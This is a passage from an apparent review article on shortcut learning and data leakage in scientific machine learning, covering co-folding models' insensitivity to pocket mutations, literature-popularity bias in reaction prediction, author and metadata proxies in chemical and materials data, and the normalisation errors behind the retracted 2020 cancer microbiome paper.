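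*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which Graber co-wrote, then tested GEMS more strictly. For each of seven proteins, it held out of training every complex whose pocket resembled that protein's. The correlation for GEMS was 0.815 on CASF but averaged 0.470 on the seven held-out groups, ranging from 0.236 to 0.717. GenScore's correlation was 0.047 on one of the groups. The smaller training sets do not explain these low correlations, because models trained on them still did well on CASF.

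Part of the drop comes from pooling, as with the AUC for the two hospitals. CASF mixes 57 proteins, so a model can score higher by predicting stronger binding for the proteins that have tight-binding ligands. This helps little within a group of similar pockets. The lower figure is closer to what a chemist choosing among ligands for one protein would get.

Benchmarks with near-copies can also lead researchers to choose the wrong design. Wei and colleagues built a model that reads only the protein's sequence and the ligand's formula, then tried adding a marker for the amino acids that line the pocket and features from ESM-2, a protein language model that GEMS also uses. Both additions improved results on CASF, so a researcher who looked only at that benchmark would have kept them, but they worsened results on all three test sets from the *Leak Proof PDBBind* split. The ESM-2 features raised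 the correlation by 0.034 on CASF and lowered it by 0.064 on the strictest *Leak Proof PDBBind* test set.

### Pockets destroyed by mutation

AlphaFold 3 predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together, using only the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. Researchers call this co-folding, and other models such as Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom do it too. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly without being given the pocket's location. The previous best was 38%.

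Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked what these four models would do if the pocket no longer worked. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Eleven of its amino acids have side chains that come within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP. The group altered all 11 in the sequence, in three ways:

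- Removal turned them into glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the contacts with ATP disappeared.
- Packing turned them into phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily side chains should fill the pocket and repel the highly charged ATP.
- Inversion replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

All four models put ATP in roughly the right place with the original sequence, and still did after removal. After packing, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left the ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it but kept it close. Several predictions had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the group repeated the test on a complex that was not in the data, the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models kept nearly the same pose throughout, and the fourth got the pose wrong even with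 the original sequence.

The group then applied the three changes to all 285 CASF complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. For each change, more than half of the ligands that the model had placed correctly stayed within 2 ångströms of their original position. The model's confidence score did little to identify these cases. Among complexes with a score above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly before the mutations and 42–52% in the same position afterwards.

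Judging these predictions requires knowing whether the ligand would really leave the mutated pocket. Nobody made the mutant proteins, but Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations of CDK2 that let the ATP move in and out of the pocket. It stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal protein, 42% after removal, and never after packing or inversion. Removal is a weak test because the emptied pocket still has room for ATP and some contacts with the protein's backbone. The models' predictions for packing and inversion are much harder to defend. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if it does not bind, but it could have put it elsewhere on the protein's surface.

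Changing the ligand gave less uniform results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose bound to an enzyme, to block the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. In their simulations, glucose stayed bound 91% of the time with no methyl groups, 81% with one, 6% with two and not at all with more. Boltz-1 still placed the fully methylated sugar near the original site. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the site after the first methyl group was added. They count this as the expected response, although in their simulations the sugar with one methyl group usually stayed bound.

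Masters and colleagues suggest why the models do not respond to mutations. Before making a prediction, most co-folding programs search databases for related proteins and give the network their aligned sequences and often their structures. A few mutations in the pocket will probably not change what the search finds, so much of the network's input stays the same.

A larger experiment fits this explanation. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) gave 200 proteins mutations chosen to be as disruptive as possible. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins with 40% of their amino acids changed. ESMFold, which does not use alignments, predicted sharply different structures once 20–40% had changed. The two programs also differ in other ways, and the comparison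 shows only that ESMFold is more sensitive to mutations, because the mutants' true structures are unknown.

Alignments are probably not the whole explanation. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues ran Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, with and without an alignment on 50 proteins from families with many known structures and 50 that were the only members of their family in PDBbind. The alignment raised the share of correct poses from 2% to 46% for the isolated proteins, but the share was 66% either way for the well-studied families. All the complexes dated from before 2020, so Boltz-2 may have trained on them. Even so, it could evidently recognise a familiar family without an alignment, and it might do so even when the pocket is mutated.

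### Hundreds of new ligands for a known protein

In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested the models on a real drug project, whereas the mutation tests had used proteins that do not exist in nature. The project targeted Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. It had produced X-ray structures for 551 ligands that the group had not yet disclosed, and 489 were clear enough to use. This was a *prospective test*, one that uses measurements made or released only after the model was fixed, so none of the answers could have been in the training data.

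AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. The docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%, even though the researchers gave it an X-ray structure of Mac1 with an earlier inhibitor in the pocket and gave the co-folding models only the sequence. But docking was also at a disadvantage, because it kept the protein rigid.

The group also compared each new ligand with the most similar one public before the models' training cut-off dates. AlphaFold 3's error did not correlate meaningfully with that similarity. The model placed some ligands to within 1 ångström even though they had little in common with any earlier ligand. Copying the pose of a near-identical ligand cannot explain these results.

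Up to 326 of the project's earlier Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the models' cut-offs, and most of the 489 new ligands belong to four structural groups. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the success rates. They add that Boltz-2 did worst of the three co-folding models, even though its later cut-off gave it access to more Mac1 structures.

The models mostly failed to predict changes in the protein's shape. Some ligands twist part of Mac1's backbone. AlphaFold 3 predicted this twist in 4 of 19 cases, and also predicted it for eight ligands that do not cause it. Other ligands push a loop open by about 8 ångströms, which AlphaFold 3 predicted in none of 20 cases. Yet it often put the ligand in the right place even when it got the shape of the surrounding pocket wrong. Kim and colleagues interpret this as support for the view that the models learn specific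 patterns of interaction rather than the underlying physics.

Binding strength was harder to predict. The group had measured it for 202 of the ligands. Boltz-2, which has a component for predicting it, ordered these ligands well, with a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and measured strengths. But its average error was about 1.6 kilocalories per mole, larger than the 0.93 that would result from assigning every ligand the average strength. A linear correction reduced the error to about 0.7, but the group fitted that correction to the same measurements.

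The last test was closest to DUD-E's original purpose, except that laboratory tests had confirmed the non-binders. In three earlier projects, chemists had used docking to pick hundreds of varied molecules, made them, and found that many did not bind. Kim and colleagues rescored these molecules using AlphaFold 3's confidence in its predicted pose and Boltz-2's predicted binding strength.

| Method | Correct Mac1 poses | AUC, σ₂ receptor | AUC, AmpC enzyme | AUC, dopamine D4 receptor |
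|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.464 |
| Boltz-2 | 53% | 0.838 | 0.681 | about 0.71 |
| DOCK3.7 | 40% | 0.788 | 0.765 | about 0.71 |

The model that was best at placing known binders performed close to chance at recognising them. Docking did about as well as Boltz-2 overall and is roughly ten thousand times faster. Kim and colleagues warn that docking had an advantage because the molecules had been selected using docking, though the lists included some with poor docking scores.

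### How both findings can be true

Suppose that a co-folding model used only the protein's family F and the ligand L, so that

predicted pose = g(F, L),

and made no use of the atoms that actually line the pocket. In nature, proteins of one family usually have similar pockets, so F is a good guide to the pocket and g can be accurate. Mac1 is such a case: the family was familiar, the pocket was intact and only the ligands were new. Masters and colleagues did the reverse. They changed the pocket and left the rest of the sequence alone, so F looked the same and g gave the old answer. The Mac1 test could not have revealed this failure, because every ligand in it went into the same working pocket.

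The formula is too simple to describe AlphaFold 3, which moved a good share of the ligands when their pockets changed. Learning g is also not trivial. Placing an unfamiliar ligand in Mac1 to within 1 ångström requires matching parts of the new molecule to the parts of the old ones they replace, and AlphaFold 3 did this better than a physics-based program. Masters and colleagues also found that predictions for proteins with more training examples were no less sensitive to mutation, which is evidence against plain memorisation of individual complexes.

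*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), which covers four models and 2,600 test systems, shows that accuracy clearly rises with the similarity between the test complex and the training data. This is expected if family matters this much. Kim and colleagues saw no such trend because they compared ligands within one protein, which held the protein's similarity to the training data constant.

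Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found the same dependence for predicted binding strength. They grouped about 18,800 complexes by how many structures PDBbind holds for the protein's family, and tested Nesso-1, a recent co-folding model that predicts affinity. Its correlation rose from about 0.1 for families with a single structure to about 0.5 for those with more than 300. A random forest tested on families it had not trained on showed no such rise. For families with five structures or fewer, the forest scored higher than Nesso-1, 0.411 to 0.324. The number of structures only approximates what a model trained on, and the researchers say that rare families may also be harder for other reasons.

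Another test used an outside target with 643 newly released compounds and only two earlier structures in its family. Sorting the compounds by molecular weight gave a rank correlation of 0.469 with their measured strength. Nesso-1 reached 0.486 and Boltz-2 reached 0.395.

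## Publication habits hidden in chemical and materials data

The yields in the *Science* dispute came from a robot that ran every combination on its plates. Most large chemical datasets instead come from thousands of published papers. Each entry exists because a chemist chose to try that molecule under those conditions and then publish the result. A model can learn to predict the recorded results from those choices.

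### How habits enter the record

Chemists now report at least 5,000 new Buchwald–Hartwig couplings a year. According to *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?*, the reported yields tend to be high, possibly because chemists kept working on the reactions that went badly. Until 2014, the median yield in patents was 20–30% lower than in other publications, but the gap has since almost disappeared. A model that could infer when a reaction was published and whether it appeared in a patent could therefore use that information to help predict its yield.

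Chemists' choices of reaction conditions also change over time. In *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions* (2022), Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues used AstraZeneca's electronic notebooks to train models that predict what to add to the starting materials. The models' top three suggestions included the recorded choice about 90% of the time. But the group warns that such models need regular retraining, because the company's chemists changed their choices markedly over the years. The reaction itself does not change, so the models partly learned what chemists preferred, or had available, in a given period.

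Even experiments run in bulk by machines reflect human choices. Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues analysed 66,000 such experiments at the drug company Roche in *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (2026). They note that people bring biases to designing the plates and analysing the data.

### Popular conditions for the Suzuki coupling

The Suzuki–Miyaura coupling uses palladium to join two carbon atoms, one attached to a halogen and the other to boron. Several solvents and bases may work for a given pair of molecules, and chemists would like a model to pick the best. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could learn to do this from published data. They used 16,748 couplings from Reaxys, a database of published chemistry, and sorted the bases into seven classes and the solvents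 into either six broad classes or 13 narrow ones.

Their baseline ignored the molecules and ranked the classes by how often they appear in the literature. They compared it with neural networks that received the structures of both molecules. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the class in the paper. The best of the simple networks, which used structural fingerprints, did as follows:

| Task | Popularity, first guess | Network, first guess | Popularity, top three | Network, top three |
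|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 classes | 76.8% | 80.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Solvent, 6 classes | 29.8% | 51.7% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Solvent, 13 classes | 29.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 67.0% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not do significantly better than guesses based on popularity. That conclusion is fair for bases, but the models' 22-point lead on the first guess for solvents is hard to dismiss. More advanced networks scored lower, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage. The group gave rare solvents extra weight in training, then measured plain accuracy, which rewards a model for favouring common ones.

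Still, the network's lead is weak evidence that it learned chemistry, because the score measures how often it matches the chemist's choice, not whether that choice was good. A paper often reports many couplings run in the same solvent, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. A network could then predict the solvent correctly by associating a family of molecules with the solvent that laboratory used.

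As a better test, the group trained networks to predict yield from the molecules and the conditions, so that the highest predicted yield would identify the best conditions. The average error was about 16 percentage points, no better than the 16.3 from always guessing the mean yield of 77%. The predictions depended little on the conditions, differing by only 5–10 points between the best and worst, compared with 20–30 in real experiments.

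The group also found 316 pairs of reactions that used the same two molecules under different conditions, with yields more than 10 percentage points apart. A useful model should identify which conditions gave the higher yield. Three published models were right for 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3% of the pairs, and choosing the more popular conditions was right for 43.7%. With 316 pairs, coin flips would usually score within about 5.5 points of 50%, so even the best model did no better than guessing. The model that scored 35.4% had an advantage because its training data included all of Reaxys, and therefore these reactions. The popular conditions may have given the lower yield more often because chemists tend to publish an alternative when it beats the standard method.

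Beker and colleagues suggest that chemists often look up and copy what others have used, or use whatever is on hand, and that no description of the molecules can capture these habits. In *Machine Learning Yield Prediction from NiCOlit* (2022), Schleinitz, Langevin and colleagues likewise report that models trained on published nickel-catalysed couplings fail outside their training data, although adding chemical knowledge helped when data were scarce. Beker and colleagues propose having robots run the same reactions under many conditions, including poor ones. Several of them later co-wrote *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (2022), which describes a method that uses each round of results to choose the next experiments.

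### Recognising the chemist from the molecule

Chemists also have habits in what they make. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) recall a meeting at which an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and said "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule", referring to a well-known American chemist. They wanted to know whether a model could also recognize a molecule's maker, and whether that would help it predict which molecules act on which proteins. The two founded Leash Bio, according to Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*. The company seeks partners for its own large collection of screening data, so it has a commercial interest in the faults of public data.

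Blevins and Quigley used ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements of how molecules affect proteins. They trained a classifier to name a molecule's author from its fingerprint, choosing among 1,815 authors who each had more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules. Molecules with the same core ring structure were all placed in either the training set or the test set. The first guess was right for 27% of test molecules, and the top five guesses included a correct author for 60%, compared with 0.15% for guesses based only on how common each author is. A guess counted as correct if it matched anyone on the paper, so the classifier was identifying laboratories. The most recognisable author was Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whose large ring-shaped molecules contain building blocks that are rare elsewhere in ChEMBL. The first guess was right for 75.5% of those molecules.

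A second model then predicted whether a molecule was active against a protein. It received the protein's identity and the classifier's 1,815 probabilities, one for each author, but not the fingerprint. The table gives averages over five splits. Average precision measures how concentrated the active molecules are at the top of the ranking. Random guessing scores 0.249 because about a quarter of the molecule–protein pairs were active.

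| Input besides the protein's identity | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author-based model receives structural information indirectly, because the classifier computes the author probabilities from the molecule's structure. Blevins and Quigley's statement that the model "never sees molecular structure at all" is therefore too strong. In their own check, simple models could recover individual fingerprint features from the author probabilities, with a median AUC of about 0.9. The probabilities measure how closely a molecule resembles the work of each of 1,815 authors, so together they are in effect a detailed description of the molecule. A model could use them to learn real chemistry, unlike the random numbers in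 the C–N coupling dispute, which had no chemical content and could only identify the ingredients.

The fingerprint model was also a weak baseline, with an AUC of only 0.656. Blevins and Quigley recommend grouped splits by author, but they report no results from such a split. It would show how well the fingerprint model does on work from laboratories not in its training data.

### Predicting materials from authors, journals and years

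Jablonka ran a similar experiment on five materials science tasks, with three models for each. The direct model predicted the property from chemical descriptors. The metadata model used the same descriptors to predict who had published the material, in which journal and in what year. The proxy model predicted the property from the metadata model's predictions alone. Jablonka tested all three on the same ten random splits.

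Two of the tasks concern metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Some carry their laboratory's name, such as UiO-66, from the University of Oslo. For the heat stability data, the metadata model identified authors much better than random guessing did. For the solvent stability data, its guesses of the publication year were off by about two years on average. In a third task, on perovskite solar cells, it identified the ten most prolific authors with an F1 score of 0.318. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.)

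| Task | Entries | Proxy model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks: in the top 10% for heat stability? | 3,131 | accuracy 0.901 | accuracy 0.923 |
| Frameworks: stable when the solvent is removed? | 2,179 | accuracy 0.655 | higher |
| Perovskite solar cells: in the top 10% for efficiency? | 4,753 | accuracy 0.900 | accuracy 0.899 |
| Light-emitting molecules: wavelength | 2,119 | better than guessing the mean | better than the proxy |
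| Batteries: capacity | 33,701 | no better than guessing the mean | – |

The battery result shows that the procedure can come out negative. Jablonka takes it as evidence that such shortcuts depend on how people built the dataset and are not inevitable.

### What an accuracy of 0.90 means

The most striking figures, 0.900 against 0.899 for solar cells, are much weaker evidence than they appear. When 10% of cases are positive, a model that always predicts "no" has an accuracy of 0.90, which neither model beat. Jablonka's baseline instead picked classes at random in proportion to their frequency, predicting "yes" 10% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, well below that of both models.

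An accuracy of 0.90 does not prove that a model learned nothing, either. Let TP be the number of top materials that a model correctly flags, FP the number of false alarms and n the total. Since 90% of the materials are not in the top group, the model is right about 0.9n − FP of them, and

accuracy = (TP + 0.9n − FP)/n = 0.90 + (TP − FP)/n.

Accuracy therefore exceeds 0.90 only when more than half of the flags are correct. Very different predictors can score exactly 0.90, as in this example with 1,000 materials, 100 of them in the top group:

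| Predictor | Top materials found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Random, "yes" 10% of the time | 10 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| A fairly skilled model | 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The third predictor would be valuable to a chemist because half of its suggestions are good, compared with a tenth of random picks. But the chemist couldn't tell it from the first predictor by accuracy. The solar cell figures could therefore come from a proxy that matches a skilled direct model, from two useless models, or from one skilled model and one useless one.

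By the same formula, the direct model's score of 0.923 for heat stability means that its correct flags outnumbered its false alarms by about 70 among the 3,131 frameworks. The proxy's 0.901 means a surplus of about three. The proxy therefore recovers about 4% of the direct model's gain over "always no", although it seems to recover most of the gain over the random baseline (0.08 of 0.10).

Jablonka acknowledges that the choice of metric matters. For heat stability, the effect is smaller or absent under other metrics, or when the models predict the breakdown temperature itself. The appendix shows that the size of the solar cell effect also varies by metric. For solvent stability, the proxy beat the simple baselines on every metric and came close to the direct model on precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct. For the light-emitting molecules, it stayed between the direct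 model and the baseline. The evidence therefore supports a moderate effect in two of the five tasks, but it remains unclear for the two with the highest accuracy figures.

### An available shortcut and a used one

Even a proxy that matched the direct model on every metric would not show how the direct model works. The proxy computes g(h(X)), where X is the descriptors, h(X) is the predicted metadata and g is the rule that turns metadata into a property. The direct model computes f(X). If the two score equally well, the predicted metadata is enough to reach that score, but the direct model may rely on metadata, chemistry or both. Jablonka rightly claims only that the datasets do not rule out a non-chemical explanation.

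UiO-66 shows why the routes are hard to separate. It contains zirconium, which bonds strongly with oxygen and makes the framework resistant to heat. If one laboratory makes mostly zirconium frameworks, a model that has learned about zirconium and a model that has learned to recognise the laboratory will agree on nearly all of its products. They will disagree when that laboratory tries a metal that bonds less strongly, or when another laboratory with a different style uses zirconium, but a dataset may contain few such cases. The laboratory may also have chosen zirconium because its frameworks are stable, in which case the laboratory's habits reflect real chemical knowledge, whereas a hospital's identity provides no such knowledge about a patient's lungs.

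As a partial check, Jablonka gave the proxy the real author names, journals and years for the light-emitting molecules instead of predicted ones, so that the descriptors could not pass extra structural detail to it. The results were about the same, so bibliographic facts can evidently predict wavelength to some extent on their own. But the splits were random, so the training set could include other molecules from the same author, which are often close relatives with similar colours.

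Researchers could test whether the direct model relies on such links by holding out all the work of some laboratories and measuring how far its score falls. A small drop would be good evidence against the shortcut, but a large one would be harder to interpret. Materials from a new laboratory also tend to be chemically unfamiliar, so even a model that had learned only chemistry could perform poorly on them.

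## Data processing that wrote the diagnosis into the data

The shortcuts in chemical and materials records came from chemists' habits before anyone assembled a dataset, but researchers can also create shortcuts while cleaning the data. The best-documented case is a 2020 paper in *Nature* that claimed to identify dozens of cancers from traces of microbial DNA. Its cleaning steps gave some cancers distinctive values even where sequencing had found no microbes.

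### Microbes in tumour samples

A few microbes cause cancer, such as human papillomavirus (HPV) in the cervix and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) asked whether most cancers have characteristic microbes. The group, based at the University of California San Diego, used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour, normal tissue and blood samples that several centres had sequenced to study human genes. Sequencing machines produce millions of short fragments of DNA code, called reads. Some reads may come from microbes in the sample, so the group looked for microbial DNA among the reads that did not match the human genome.

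A program called Kraken assigned a read to a microbe if at least 31 consecutive letters matched one of about 60,000 microbial genomes. This produced counts for 1,993 genera, or groups of related species, in 17,625 samples from 33 types of cancer. After adjusting the counts, the researchers trained models to tell each cancer from all the others. They reported microbial signatures for 32 of the 33 types, and most of the models were 95–100% accurate. Other models recognised 20 cancers from blood samples. According to Retraction Watch, the study was key to the founding of the start-up Micronoma.

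Accuracy can make a poor model look good here, as it did for the solar cells. Adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, accounts for 79 of the atlas's 18,116 samples, so a model that never predicts it is right 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, noted that after the strictest removal of contaminants, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than always giving the more common answer.

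They were more troubled by the microbes that the models relied on. The model for adrenocortical carcinoma relied most on *Hepandensovirus*, which infects crustaceans. For cervical cancer the top microbe was a grapevine virus, for melanoma of the eye a genus that causes disease in coral, and for prostate cancer a microbe from deep-sea vents. These names were a good reason to check the counts, although they do not prove that a model is wrong, because a program could give a real microbe the wrong name and still count it consistently.

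### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, checked them and reported two errors. The team included members of the laboratory that had developed Kraken. They downloaded 1,255 of the samples, from bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer, and compared the supposedly non-human reads with a newer, complete version of the human genome. The average sample still contained 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads, depending on the cancer.

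Many bacterial genomes in public databases are unfinished drafts, and thousands of these contain fragments of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The San Diego group's database included many drafts but left out the human genome, so a human read could match a mislabelled fragment but not its true source. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that these fragments are usually sequences that recur throughout the human genome, so even one fragment can match a great many reads from any human sample.

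Gihawi and Ge's team recounted the microbes with a stricter human filter and a database that contained the human genome and only finished bacterial genomes. In 156 bladder samples, the three genera with the highest original counts almost disappeared:

| Genus | Original average reads per sample | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

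The team also compared the original and new read counts for each genus in each bladder cancer sample, wherever the original count was at least 10. Of these 37,258 original counts, 98.5% were at least ten times too high and only 90 were within 50% of the new value. The proportion that was at least ten times too high was 97.9% for breast cancer and 92.9% for head and neck cancer.

The recount changed both the filter and the database, so it could not separate their effects. An experiment on one bladder tumour tested the effect of the database alone. The team kept the original filter and searched the remaining reads against a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts. They found 1,434,287 matches, 98.1% of which also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the matches to *Streptococcus* fell to 10,792.

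This error undermines the claim that the models had found microbes, but it doesn't explain why they were so accurate. To explain it, human reads would have to produce a different pattern of false matches in each type of cancer, which *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (Tonkin-Hill, 2023) considered unlikely.

### A virus with no reads

The other error was in normalisation, the adjustment of measurements to make samples from different sources comparable. The atlas's samples came from many hospitals and sequencing centres, each with its own methods and contaminants. The San Diego group used two programs in turn. The first, Voom, puts counts on a logarithmic scale, which turns every zero into some other number. The second, SNM, estimates the effect of technical factors, such as the sequencing centre, and subtracts it. The group then trained its models on the adjusted numbers.

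*Hepandensovirus* shows what went wrong. Its raw count was zero in 17,624 of the 17,625 samples, and the remaining sample had two reads. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A model could therefore use the rule

H ≤ 3.078874655 → adrenocortical carcinoma,

where H is the normalised value. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own figures.) The rule catches 71/79, or 90%, of these cancers and wrongly flags about 0.4% of the other samples. For a yes-or-no rule like this, the AUC is the average of the proportion of positives it catches and the proportion of negatives it clears, here (0.899 + 0.996)/2 ≈ 0.95. The raw counts would give an AUC of almost exactly 0.5.

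The normalised values that distinguish tumours from normal tissue can be extremely close together. None of the 906 head and neck samples had any reads from another virus, *Mulikevirus*. After normalisation, 38 of the 70 normal tissue samples had the value 3.07584214 and another 18 had 3.07585718, while the vast majority of tumours had larger values. In an earlier exchange, the San Diego group had dismissed a difference of 0.006 in the *Hepandensovirus* values as insignificant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer replied that the models do not need large differences; a decision tree can use a gap of 0.006 as easily as a gap of 6.

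Gihawi and Ge's team then ran a larger negative control. They selected 66 genera and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, and filled a table with the corresponding normalised values. They used the San Diego group's code to train a model on this table for each of 32 cancers. Half of the models detected at least 94% of the tumours of their target cancer, and 14 of the 32 equalled or beat the published AUC.

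The normalised zeros worked as name tags, like the random numbers in the yield dispute, but they identified the cancer itself and not just an ingredient. The experiment shows that tags alone were enough to produce scores like the published ones. The published models may also have used other information, but *Hepandensovirus* was the most heavily weighted input in one and *Mulikevirus* in another, so those two models clearly relied on tags. *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mainly theoretical counter-argument that such patterns may not be evidence of leakage.

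### How a correction can create groups

The critics could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but they suspected its *supervised* design. Supervised normalisation is told which group each sample belongs to, so that it can remove technical differences and keep the differences between groups. In simplified form, it fits

measured value = overall level + group effect + centre effect + noise,

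and subtracts the estimated centre effect. This works well when every centre has a similar mix of groups, but it can fail badly when they specialise.

Suppose that centre 1 sequences mostly cancer A and centre 2 mostly cancer B. Neither the cancer nor the centre has any real effect on a microbe's measured level, which is 0 in 18 of 20 samples. The other two differ by chance:

| Samples | Measured | Corrected, given the cancer types | Corrected, given only the centres |
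|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of cancer A at centre 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of cancer A at centre 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 of cancer B at centre 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 of cancer B at centre 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

The supervised method estimates the centre effect by comparing samples of the same cancer from different centres. For both cancers, values at centre 2 appear to be 1 higher, so the method subtracts 1 from every sample there. All ten samples of cancer A now have the value 0 and all ten of cancer B have −1, so two chance readings have made the value a perfect marker of the diagnosis.

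Tonkin-Hill simulated the effect with 200 samples in four batches, with up to 500 species and no real groups. When two fake diseases were assigned at random, SNM removed the batch differences without adding any obvious pattern. Tonkin-Hill then linked the diseases to the batches. In two batches each sample had a five-in-six chance of disease B, and in the other two every sample had disease A. After normalisation, the samples clustered by fake disease.

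Gregory Sepich-Poore, the first author of the *Nature* paper, objected that the group had given SNM only the sample type, such as tumour, normal tissue or blood, and never the cancer type. Tonkin-Hill accepted the correction and agreed that this made false cancer signatures less likely, but pointed out that sample type was also correlated with hospital and sequencing centre.

Withholding the cancer types from the software does not make the correction safe, as the last column of the table shows. The average is −0.1 at centre 1 and 0.1 at centre 2, so a method that knows only the centres subtracts 0.2 from every sample at centre 2. The rule "above −0.1 means cancer A" is then right for all 20 samples, because the correction encodes the centre in the data and the centre predicts the cancer. This is a toy example, but it shows how a model could learn to recognise cancers from zeros.

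### The 2024 defence

The San Diego group published a full reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). The group acknowledged that the atlas's centres and hospitals had different mixes of cancers, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have leaked the cancer type indirectly. They thought the practical effect was minimal, because models trained within a single sequencing centre had equivalent AUCs on raw and normalised counts. The two sets of models also relied on similar genera.

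That comparison cannot detect tags created by correcting for the centre, because within one centre the correction shifts every sample by the same amount. In the table above, the values for centre 1 are the same before and after correction. Those tags would help only a model trained on several centres together, as the original models were. The comparison could detect tags created by correcting for the hospital, and it does show that the raw counts contained some information about cancer type.

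That information may not have come from tumour microbes. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues predicted cancer type within each sequencing centre using only the site that had supplied the tissue, with a median AUC of 0.92. If each hospital's samples pick up their own contaminants, a model can identify the hospital from the raw counts and infer the cancer type from that. As with the author and journal names in materials data, this shows that the models could have used a shortcut, but not that they did.

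The reply also disputed the claim about human DNA. Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human sequences in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, about 1%. But that percentage is a poor measure of how much the contamination affected the data, because many reads can match a single fragment of human sequence. In a better test, they discarded all 145 genera with an affected genome, and the models did about as well as before. This is good evidence that those genera were not essential to the models, though it doesn't show that the remaining counts came from microbes in the tumours.

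They blamed the inflated counts mainly on the older human genome they had used for filtering, since the complete version did not yet exist. When they used the critics' database and filtered with the complete genome, the microbial counts fell by a factor of 25 on average. The lack of a complete genome is a reasonable defence of their choices in 2020, but the drop confirms that the older filter had let through large numbers of human reads.

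Finally, they repeated the whole analysis using the critics' methods, keeping only 294 genera known to live in or on people. The models could still tell 24 cancers apart using tumour samples, with an average AUC of 0.965 for pairs of cancers. This result does not depend on shrimp viruses or the original normalisation, but it still depends on the atlas, where hospital and cancer type are closely linked.

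Tonkin-Hill had tried to break that link by using normal tissue from the same cancer type and centre to remove background microbes. A model trained on the remaining counts identified the right cancer for only 6% of tumours, while always naming the most common type would have scored 11%. This result is weak evidence because the posted code appears to compare the predictions with true cancer types listed in a different order, which would give a score near chance whatever the model had learned. Tonkin-Hill also warned that the method could remove a real signal if a cancer's microbes also live in the surrounding normal tissue.

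### Retractions and later surveys

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert review of the criticisms and replies confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the study, nevertheless maintained that its major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

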